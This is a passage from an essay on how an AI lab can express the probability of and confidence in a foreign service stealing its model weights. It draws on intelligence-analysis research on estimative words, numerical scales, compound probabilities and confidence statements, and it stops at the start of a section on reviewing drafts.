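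Another objection is that the tasks were short and artificial. Mandel and colleagues concede that real problems are messier, but see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should help with a hard one. That reply is only partly persuasive, because a method for keeping track of evidence can't help much when all the evidence fits on one page. With two hundred log entries and a month of interviews, people forget things, and a table may prevent that. ACH users were more likely to identify all twelve clues, which hints at such a benefit, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to better conclusions.

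### Applying the results to an AI lab

None of these experiments involved an AI lab or a break-in, but some of the errors are general enough that a lab should still expect them. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis, finds no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or order effects work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere. Order effects probably depend on how much information there is, whether people rely on memory, and whether they will have to answer for their judgment.

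People's tendency to give too much probability to possibilities they judge separately should also carry over, so it matters how an author asks about theft. In an earlier study by Mandel, students forecast the chance of a terrorist attack. When they judged attacks by al-Qaeda and attacks by anyone else separately, the two probabilities added up to an average of 2.4 times the probability they gave for any attack.

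Suppose the lab's author estimates a 10% chance that the service will copy the weights in 2027, then separately estimates the chance of theft through the data centre, the cloud supplier and an insider at 8%, 7% and 9%. These add up to 24%. If each figure is the chance that its route is the first to succeed, the three should add up to 10%, so the author has to decide which numbers to change. Scaling the three down to total 10% would be a mistake if the author had forgotten about the supplier when making the overall estimate.

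No test described here shows whether ACH helps people notice deception, which is a large gap because an intelligence service attacking a lab may plant false clues. The researchers told the British analysts that the captive had taken a truth serum, to keep them from worrying about lies. The tribe and graffiti problems also concerned facts that were already settled, such as who someone was, so they provide little evidence about forecasting what a service will do over the next year, when there is no reliable base rate and the true explanation may not be on the list.

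No controlled test of ACH with human analysts appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. *Before the Action* (2026) gives language models written versions of ACH, the assumptions check and other techniques, and compares the hypotheses the models generate. The comparison is relevant to a lab that uses AI to draft its assessments, but it doesn't show whether the techniques help the people who read the drafts.

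A lab could test ACH on its own old security alerts. It has hundreds whose causes its engineers have since established, which is more than most intelligence agencies have for the questions they care about. The security team could hide the causes, ask half the analysts to use ACH and let the others work as they like, then compare each analyst's probabilities with the known causes. The alerts should include the usual share of misdirected backups, because a test using only dramatic incidents would hide the base-rate problem.

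## Expressing likelihood in words or numbers

Ordinary words often fail to convey a team's probability estimate to readers. In March 1951, US intelligence officials wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls answering that the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. One had meant a 20% chance, another 80%, and the rest something in between.

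The board members had gone over the sentence together and thought they agreed. People can easily agree on a vague phrase because each of them can read their own opinion into it. If five people at the lab approve the sentence "There is a serious possibility that the service will steal the weights", they may also disagree about how likely the theft is without realizing it, and the lab's board may not realize it either.

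Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to solve the problem with a chart. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started with the numbers and chose five phrases to match: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%), each give or take 5 to 12 points. They reserved "possible" for events whose chances nobody could estimate, and ruled out modified versions such as "serious possibility".

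Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the author chooses the word. Kent accepted that this was true, and deplored it. The CIA's later introduction to the essay says that his efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail".

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, describe a more serious misunderstanding. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

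### The American and British scales

ICD 203 now gives each probability term a numerical range, and analysts may choose between two sets of terms. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, whose ranges are approximate.

| US term | Alternative US term | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
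| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
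| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one of the two sets of US terms. Analysts who mix the two sets must add a note saying that the paired terms mean the same thing.

The British left gaps between the bands on purpose. Omand (2010), in *Science advice and the management of risk in government and business*, explained that the gaps in an earlier version prevented arguments about whether something belonged at the top of one grade or the bottom of the next. Defence Intelligence (2023), part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, adds that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. But an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% still has to choose between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely". American analysts have a smaller version of this problem at exactly 20%, which falls in two bands.

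Readers also need to know which edition of a scale the author used. In the version Omand presented, a 30% chance was a "realistic possibility", but on the current yardstick it is "unlikely". A lab comparing an old British assessment with a new one could mistake the change in wording for a fall in the threat. Kent had already noticed that when an event matters a great deal, calling a 30% chance of it "unlikely" sounds more dismissive than the author intends.

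### What readers take the words to mean

A scale helps only if readers know it and use it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave the lowest and highest numbers they thought the authors meant, along with their best estimate. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four layouts.

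| Layout | Average overlap with the ICD 203 range | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Word, with a link to the full table | 39% | 64% |
| Word, with the range appearing under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| Word, with the range in brackets after it | 66% | 82% |

Overlap is the part that two ranges share, divided by the whole span they cover. For example, if a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover, an overlap of 53%.

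The link helped little, mainly because people rarely used it. Only 47% of those given the link ever opened the table, typically for two of the eight sentences. A glossary at the back of the lab's assessment would probably help no more. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, criticised the overlap measure as "unduly punitive", but their analysis of the same data strengthened the conclusion that current methods do not get the meaning across.

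Readers disagreed most about the negative terms. Their best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for an AI lab, because an author writing about the theft of model weights will mostly need these negative terms.

Professional analysts don't reliably follow the official scales either. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well various percentages fitted eight common phrases, and used the answers to build a new scale. They then tested it on 27 British analysts, whose interpretations of the phrases fell within the new scale's ranges 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the US scale and 56% for the British scale of the time.

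This test put the US scale at a disadvantage. The Canadian analysts rated only multiples of ten, and the British did a similar task, but no multiple of ten lies in the scale's 1–5% or 95–99% ranges. Even so, both groups read "remote chance" as strikingly high, with the best-fitting number averaging 23% among the Canadians and 17% among the British. An author who calls theft a "remote" possibility may mean one chance in fifty, while a colleague takes it to mean one in five.

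### What rounding costs

Using a word instead of a number also loses information, even when the reader knows exactly what range the word stands for. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 forecasters gave percentages for 380 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. Friedman and colleagues moved each percentage to the middle of the range it fell in and calculated how much less accurate the forecasts became.

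They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Forecasts rounded into | Average rise in error, all forecasters | Average rise in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ICD 203 bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
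| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% | 562% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year. Their errors were already small, so a few questions could inflate their average losses. Their median losses were 1.7% for the ICD 203 bands and 142% for two bands. For everyone else, losses from the ICD 203 bands were very small. The study is much stronger evidence against writing only "likely" or "unlikely" than against using the seven-band scale.

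The tournament differed from a lab's threat assessment. The forecasters were volunteers, they made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, and the researchers rounded the forecasts themselves instead of asking some people to forecast in words. The Brier score is also insensitive to differences between small probabilities. If the true chance of theft is 1%, a forecast of 5% worsens the expected score by only 0.0016, but a board using that forecast would overestimate the expected loss fivefold.

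Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that finer numbers improved accuracy most for very rare events. The study supports this for superforecasters. Across all forecasters, rounding every probability below about 14% to a single value raised the error by 3.4% on average but slightly lowered it on the median question, presumably because many people made forecasts that were too extreme. An author with no record of good forecasts should therefore be wary of writing "0.5%" on instinct, and should be able to show how they reached the figure.

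### The case against numbers

The usual objection to numbers is that they imply more knowledge than the analyst has. The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data. Mark Lowenthal, who spent three decades in and around US intelligence, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction.

In the tournament, rounding forecasts to seven equal bands measurably reduced accuracy on 42% of the questions, and the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability. But this evidence does not justify a figure as precise as "37%". When free to choose any number, forecasters used multiples of five about three quarters of the time, and an author who does the same, or gives a range, avoids most of the false precision.

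Analysts may also dislike numbers. Dhami and Mandel found in *Words or numbers?* (2021) that, after the intelligence failure over Iraq, virtually all intelligence organisations that set rules on probability chose standard words. Wintle and colleagues describe an exception, a Canadian intelligence unit where Alan Barnes promoted numbers from 2004 to 2011. His analysts wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". They resisted at first, partly because readers might think the figures were calculated scientifically. Barnes reported that they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgments, although he was describing his own reform.

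Analysts may not even use the official words. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only "a tiny percentage" used the ICD 203 framework, but gives no count. The analyst adds that colleagues often wrote "likely" and "unlikely", which are both on the ICD 203 scale, so it is hard to tell how often they departed from it.

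The former analyst proposes replacing ICD 203's seven bands with four, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. Only the two end bands are that narrow, and "likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25 points. Four bands would suit an AI lab badly because the proposed "unlikely" appears to cover everything below 30%, so an author would use the same word for a 1% and a 29% chance of losing the weights.

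Decision-makers may react badly to numbers, especially when experts offer several. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, while some analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". The differing estimates may have been uncomfortable, but they showed a real disagreement that a phrase like "serious possibility" could have concealed.

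Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested such reactions in survey experiments with national security professionals. Decision-makers who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But the people who produced the estimates became more overconfident when they had to give numbers, and the weakest forecasters were affected most. This overconfidence may be fairly easy to reduce. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, reports that two minutes of training reduced it significantly.

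Words also convey advice, which some readers want. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports experiments in which words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose success was "quite uncertain", although another group gave the two phrases the same probability. "There is some chance that the service will get the weights" nudges the board towards paying for the isolated facility, and "It is doubtful that the service will get the weights" nudges it away. ICD 203 requires analysts to avoid advocacy, which is a reason to include the number.

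### Twenty attempts at a small chance

The service can try more than once, and a word that reassures the board about one operation may be alarming when applied to a year. "Almost no chance" covers 1% to 5%. If *p* is the chance that one operation succeeds and the service mounts *n* independent operations, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For 20 operations, this gives 18% if each has a 1% chance and 64% if each has a 5% chance.

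| Independent operations | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% (almost no chance) | 5% (almost no chance) |
| 5 | 5% (almost no chance) | 23% (unlikely) |
| 20 | 18% (very unlikely) | 64% (likely) |
| 50 | 39% (unlikely) | 92% (very likely) |

Two authors could therefore both write "almost no chance" about a single operation yet disagree about whether the lab will probably lose its model that year. The figure of twenty operations against one lab is invented but well within RAND's estimate of what a leading cyber power can mount in a year.

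Analysts can also work back from the overall chance of theft to the chance that each operation succeeds. In the invented case, the author puts the chance of theft during 2027 at 10%. If the service mounts 20 independent operations, each can have only about a 0.5% chance of success, or 1 in 190, which is too small for any of the terms in ICD 203.

Real operations are seldom fully independent, because they meet the same defences. Suppose the author thinks those defences are equally likely to be good, giving each operation a 1% chance of success, or poor, giving it a 9% chance. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success in 20 operations is 52% instead of 64%. In the extreme case, all 20 operations depend on one hidden flaw and succeed or fail together, so that chance is 5%. But the service may learn from each failure and do better next time.

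The assessment should at least state whether a probability applies to one operation or to the whole year, how many operations the author expects, and how much their chances of success depend on the same weakness, because a more precise adjective can't convey these details.

### Four likely steps

A theft also takes several steps, and this pushes the probability the other way. The service might have to trick an employee into revealing a password, use it to enter the internal network, gain permission to read the weights, and copy the files out before anyone stops it. Suppose the author judges each step "likely", assuming that the previous ones have succeeded. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, so the chance that all four succeed is between

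0.55⁴ = 9% and 0.80⁴ = 41%.

The whole operation is therefore "very unlikely" or "unlikely" to succeed, although a board member who reads "likely" four times could easily conclude the opposite. If the service makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is between 25% and 79%, a range so wide that the original "likely" is almost useless.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose the service is equally likely to have assigned a strong team, which succeeds at each step 90% of the time, or a weak one, which succeeds 45% of the time. Someone who assesses each step separately will give it a 67.5% chance of success, which works out to 21% over four steps. The true figure is 35%, because a team that has completed the first steps is probably the strong one.

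An author can also make almost any operation look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of success, multiplying those chances gives about 11% for the whole operation. A chain describes only one route, so its probability leaves out the chance that the service bribes an employee or breaks into the cloud supplier instead.

### Replacing words with ranges and simulation

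One way to avoid these problems is to keep the uncertainty as numbers until the end. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this in models of nine kinds of cyberattack in which the attacker uses AI. Each model has four parts: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. The steps of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

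The team first estimated the risk without AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. For one of the nine risk models, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how much AI would change each part of the risk, at different levels of performance on two hacking benchmarks. They followed the Delphi method, giving ranges as well as best guesses, discussing their disagreements and then estimating again. For the other risk models, the team used language models to simulate experts. The team then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly drew a random value from each range and calculated the resulting damage. This produced a spread of possible results instead of one phrase.

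In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the total risk. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The simulated experts generally predicted a smaller increase than the human experts and expressed less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. Their models cover economic damage from AI-assisted attacks, not the theft of weights. They claim the models let people who disagree find the specific estimate on which they differ.

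A lab can do a small version by hand. The next table, in which all the numbers are invented, combines three values for the number of operations in 2027 with three for the chance that each operation succeeds. Each cell shows the chance of at least one theft.

| Operations in the year | 0.1% each | 0.5% each | 3% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 2% | 14% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 46% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 78% |

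If all nine combinations are equally likely, the author's overall probability is their average, 20%, whereas the middle values alone give 10%. The bottom right cell contributes almost nine of those 20 percentage points. Before working on the wording, the author should therefore check whether a 3% chance per operation is realistic, for instance by hiring a team to attack the lab's defences.

### When to use a word, a number or both

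If the board may act on a judgment, the author should use the ICD 203 term followed by a number, as in "very unlikely (about 10%)". Ho and colleagues recommend this combination and point out that the number can be more precise than the term's usual range when the evidence allows. If the evidence does not support a single figure, the author can give a range, as in "very unlikely (5–15%)".

A number alone is better for calculations, for comparing options, and for chances below 1%, which are easier to grasp when written as, for example, "about 1 in 200". Suppose the author puts the chance of theft in 2027 at 18% with the present defences and 6% with the isolated facility. Both are "very unlikely", so a board that saw only the words might conclude that the facility achieves nothing, when it would remove two thirds of the risk.

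A word alone is enough for a minor point that nobody will act on or use in a calculation, such as "The vendor will probably publish another report this spring." If a decision later depends on that report, the author should add a number.

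## Stating confidence separately from likelihood

The board can't tell from a probability alone how well founded it is. Suppose a coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. An analyst can put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 50% with high confidence. If a hacking group that nobody has heard of threatens to break into the lab, the analyst may also put its chance of success at 50%, having no reason to lean either way, but should have low confidence in that estimate.

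Someone who had to bet once, immediately, could treat the two estimates alike. They differ in how they respond to news. If the coin comes up heads three more times, the estimate stays at about 50%. If the group breaks into three similar companies in three attempts, the estimate should rise sharply. An analyst who started out thinking that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible can use the formula

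(successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2),

which gives 50% before the three attacks and 80% after them.

### Why the two need separate sentences

In ICD 203, likelihood refers to an event, and confidence refers to the basis for the analyst's judgment about it. That basis can include the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. ODNI prohibits analysts from putting the two in one sentence "to avoid confusion". Analysts don't have to use a confidence level, but they must explain their uncertainty either way.

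The lab's author should therefore put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, such as "The service is very unlikely (about 10%) to copy the weights during 2027. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because we have complete logs for our own data centre but none from the cloud supplier." The author should not combine them, as in "We have moderate confidence that the service is very unlikely to copy the weights."

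The rule is meant to prevent ambiguity like that in a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran. Analysts judged "with high confidence" that Iran would not be technically capable of producing enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. Wheaton's 2008 blog post *Looking at the Fine Print* pointed out that this sentence gives no likelihood. A reader could take "high confidence" to mean that the analysts felt sure, that the outcome was very likely, or that their estimate of the likelihood had a small margin of error, which makes no sense when no estimate is given.

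Wheaton also recalled a student's thesis that compared about forty years of estimates with what happened later. Judgments containing a probability word were right about 75% of the time, and those phrased as certainties about 50%. This account is second-hand, and the two groups may have covered different kinds of questions. Still, it gives authors no reason to leave out the probability when the evidence feels strong.

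Complaints from senior readers led to the rule. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance on the difference between confidence and likelihood, according to the National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024. Analysts had to state the two separately in material for the President's Daily Brief and in products of the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the national estimates. Cardillo promised to make this the standard everywhere, and it became part of ICD 203 in 2015.

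Readers may still confuse confidence with likelihood. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with about 1,100 people, 41 of them intelligence analysts, in which experts and non-experts alike consistently did so. A confidence term should mainly affect how wide a range people give around an estimate, but it had more effect on where they placed the estimate. A board member who reads "very unlikely" and then "low confidence" may therefore infer a different probability from the one the author meant.

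In the experiments in *Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023), numerical ranges helped people understand the probability phrases in reports on military operations, but not the confidence levels. Explaining where the analyst's uncertainty came from was more promising. In one of the two experiments that tested this, it brought people's approval of an operation more into line with the stated confidence.

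### Three levels without a definition

The university's paper, which uses information up to April 2019, is mostly a history of attempts to make confidence levels work. ICD 203 did not define the levels, so agencies set their own criteria for high, moderate and low. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception. An assessment with excellent sources and a weak assumption could therefore be rated "high" at one agency and "moderate" at another. Even agencies working on a joint assessment can disagree about the level, as they did over Russian interference in the 2016 US election.

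Analysts tried to express uncertainty on two scales long before ICD 203. According to a CIA history, Andrew Marshall, who headed a National Security Council committee on intelligence, complained to agency heads in 1973 that their methods were unsatisfactory. Such complaints helped prompt a 1976 Defense Intelligence Agency trial in which analysts gave a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter for their confidence in the source material. The agency dropped the trial. In 1984 an intelligence committee produced a "Confidence Level Table" that matched phrases about likelihood to numerical ranges, confusing the two concepts that ICD 203 later tried to separate.

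The 2015 rule did not settle the matter either. The National Intelligence Council hired a contractor to clarify what the levels meant, a working group looked for better methods, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. Meanwhile, analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most products. The university's paper gives no count, but the habit would be easy to understand, because an analyst who picks "moderate" avoids both being confidently wrong and having to admit that the evidence is thin. When analysts give nearly everything the same level, readers learn almost nothing from it, as with the Army's B2 grade.

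The paper that ODNI released sets out four options:

- Reinforce the levels by giving every agency the same clear definitions, after a trial that is allowed to fail.
- Refine the idea itself, on the grounds that agencies borrowed it from statistics and lost the calculations behind it.
- Replace the levels with another way of conveying uncertainty.
- Do nothing.

The university's authors asked readers to choose among these and did not recommend one. They doubted that better guidance would be enough, because they suspected the idea itself was the problem. The current ICD 203 still lists what confidence may be based on without defining the three levels.

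Britain has gone furthest with shared criteria. Its government analysts rate confidence with a common tool that covers the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what causes the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. That statement is probably more useful to a board than the rating, because "moderate confidence" might describe either good information about a fast-changing attacker or poor information about a stable one.

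### Almost certain, with low confidence

The university's authors use two imaginary countries to show how likelihood and confidence are linked. They find it plausible for analysts to judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. They call it nonsensical to judge with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade.

Analysts should rarely call an invasion 95% likely while reporting low confidence. Countries rarely invade each other on any given day, so reaching 95% takes strong evidence about the particular case. Analysts who have that evidence shouldn't have low confidence, and the 95% is hard to defend without it.

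But the same pairing can make sense when the certainty comes from general knowledge. Suppose the lab has lost yesterday's access logs. If the chance of a theft during the year is 10%, spread evenly over the days, the chance that one happened yesterday is less than 1 in 3,000. The author can write that the service almost certainly did not copy the weights yesterday, and admit to having no evidence about that day.

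Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, used this pairing in 2007 when he briefed President Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, quote his recollection that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, "of course it is", but that he could find no other parts of the programme and so had only low confidence. Bush decided not to strike because his policy required an imminent threat, and low confidence made one hard to show. Israel destroyed the site later that year.

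Friedman and Zeckhauser describe the evidence somewhat inconsistently. They first write that the analysts had no reliable evidence that the site was military, and later that these analysts had more reliable evidence than those searching for Osama bin Laden. Even so, Bush evidently found the pairing meaningful.

There is also an arithmetical limit on how shaky a 95% estimate can be. If new evidence could cut it to 50%, the chance of finding such evidence can be at most 10%, because even if the estimate otherwise rose to 100%, the average would be

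0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

"Almost certain" with "low confidence" is therefore close to nonsense if low confidence means that the estimate will probably change a lot, but reasonable if it means that the analyst has little evidence about the particular case. Neither the university's example nor the label "low confidence" distinguishes these meanings.

### Splitting confidence into three parts

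Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts report three things in place of the single level.

The reliability of the available evidence is how far the judgment rests on facts about this case rather than on what the analyst already believed. In standard decision theory, it doesn't change how someone should bet, but it matters for fairness. After the February transfer, the lab's team put the chance of a deliberate insider leak at 48%. That estimate would not justify suspending the employee whose account made the transfer, because no evidence points to that person rather than someone with a stolen password.

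The range of reasonable opinion is how much informed people could disagree. It can be wide even when the evidence is good. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of climate scientists, who run rigorous simulations but get different results from different models.

Responsiveness to new information is how much the estimate could change if the analysts kept working with the time and money available. When officials first told President Obama in 2010 that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, he asked them to find out more. By the spring of 2011 they still could not identify who lived there, but they had run out of practical ways to learn more, and the risk that the occupants would leave was growing. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's account, responsiveness was the only part of the uncertainty that had changed much, and it determined the timing of the raid.

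They tested the three parts on 223 military officers and civilian officials at the US National War College in 2016. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after a terrorist warning. The researchers randomly varied the probability by 15 percentage points, for example giving a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building. They also varied whether the analysts had little or much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed with each other, and whether further work could change the analysts' view. Participants then rated four statements on a seven-point scale. The table, from the supplement *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, shows how each change moved the average rating.

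| Change in the report | Approve the action | Gather more information first | Ethically problematic | Hard to defend in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points higher | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| Much reliable evidence, not little | +0.25 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Little disagreement, not much | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Estimate unlikely to change | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.05 | −0.14 |

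Whether the estimate could change mattered most to participants when they were choosing between acting and waiting, and hardly at all when they were judging the ethics of acting. Reliable evidence mattered most for defending the action in public. Disagreement made participants want to wait mainly when the analysts did not expect their view to change.

The effects are modest, and chance could explain the effect of evidence on approval and the effects of the possibility of change on the last two ratings. A few others become less certain under a different statistical model. The experiment shows that professionals respond sensibly to the three parts, but it can't show whether they decide better with them than with a label, because no group read only "high confidence" or "low confidence".

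Writers can tell the parts apart too. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three parts for each one. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. On whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, they tended to say that there was plenty of reliable evidence and that they were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree.

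### Act now or test first

For a board with a vote coming up, the possibility of change is usually the most useful of the three. In an example with invented numbers, the author thinks there is a 60% chance that the lab's present defences leave the service a route to the weights. The isolated facility costs $20 million. If the route exists, the facility would prevent an expected $40 million in losses over the year, so the board should buy it if the chance of a route is above 50%, as it is here.

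But the lab could first spend six weeks and $500,000 on a security test. If an experienced outside team is allowed to attack everything, including the cloud supplier's copy, the result could move the estimate to 30% or 85%. If the team is allowed to examine only the staff login page, the result could move the estimate only to 55% or 65%.

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) gives a way to check such figures. The possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out to today's estimate. For the broad test, today's estimate of 60% requires a 55% chance of rising to 85% and a 45% chance of falling to 30%. An author who thinks the two results are equally likely should give 57.5% today. For the narrow test, the two results must be equally likely.

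The board would buy the facility whatever the result of the narrow test, so that test can't improve its decision. After the broad test, it would buy at 85% but not at 30%, where the expected loss is only $12 million.

| Expected cost | Broad test (30% or 85%) | Narrow test (55% or 65%) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the facility now | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Test first: facility, or losses without it | $16.4 million | $20.0 million |
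| Test first: fee | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Test first: losses from six weeks' delay | $2.1 million | $2.8 million |
| **Test first: total** | **$19.0 million** | **$23.3 million** |

The board should therefore run the test before voting if it is the broad one, but skip it and buy the facility now if it is the narrow one. The decisions differ even though both estimates have the same probability and would probably both get the label "moderate confidence".

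The broad test's advantage is small and depends on the test's speed and the facility's price. If the test took three months, buying the facility immediately would be cheaper. If the facility cost $8 million, it would be worth buying at any chance above 20%, so even a result of 30% would leave the decision unchanged. An author can't tell whether an estimate is firm enough without knowing what the board would do differently if the estimate changed.

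### How people read low confidence about COVID-19

US agencies' judgments on the origin of COVID-19 are a public example of low confidence. In a declassified assessment from 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from an animal. The FBI judged with moderate confidence that a laboratory incident was the most likely cause, and other agencies could not choose between the two explanations. In 2023 the Energy Department came to favor the laboratory explanation, with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA also judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, but said that both remained plausible.

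The 2021 assessment and the CIA's statement put the confidence level and the comparison of likelihoods in the same sentence, which ICD 203 seems to forbid. They also omit how large the difference in likelihood is. Two agencies that put the probability of a laboratory origin at 55% and 45% are only ten points apart, but in public they appear on opposite sides. The CIA's change of position could have been a shift of a few points or a large one.

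Many news reports led with the explanation each agency favoured and treated the low confidence as a qualification. In April 2025 the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin of the virus, though no agency had publicly expressed such certainty. Other readers made the opposite mistake of dismissing the judgments as guesses, although an analyst can weigh weak evidence carefully and still find that it favours one explanation.

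The label also doesn't show how much more anyone could learn by waiting. The agencies thought in 2021 that they would probably need China's cooperation to reach a firm conclusion, so they had little reason to expect a few more months of work to settle the question. An AI lab with low confidence in its own alarms, by contrast, can learn more soon by testing them.

### A template for a confidence statement

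If a lab uses the three confidence levels, it should define them in the assessment and apply the same definitions to every judgment. It can leave the levels out if the author explains the evidence, the disagreement and what could change the estimate. The template includes a confidence level but does not rely on it.

> [Event] is [probability word] (about [number]) by [date], if [conditions]. We have [high, moderate or low] confidence in this judgment, which rests mainly on [evidence]. We have no direct evidence about [gap], and we assume [assumption]. Colleagues who saw the same evidence put the chance between [lowest] and [highest]. They disagree mainly about [point]. By [date], [test or new source] could move our estimate to [lower number] or [higher number]. At [number], we would change our advice on [decision].

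For the 60% estimate and the broad test, the author might fill it in like this, again with invented details:

> Our present defences probably (about 60%) leave a route by which the service could reach the weights during 2027. We have low confidence in this judgment. It rests mainly on a 2025 audit of our data centre and interviews with two engineers. We have no direct evidence about the cloud supplier's defences, and we assume they are as good as ours. Three colleagues who saw the same evidence put the chance at 45%, 60% and 75%. They disagree mainly about how quickly our staff would notice an intruder. An outside team could test all our defences within six weeks, and the results could move our estimate to 30% or 85%. At 30%, we would advise against buying the isolated facility.

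## Reviewing the draft and protecting it from pressure

An author can fill in that template and still reach the wrong conclusion, or slant the conclusion to suit whoever is paying. US intelligence agencies have people other than the author grade finished analysis, and they give analysts a way to complain if a superior pressures them.

### How agencies check their work

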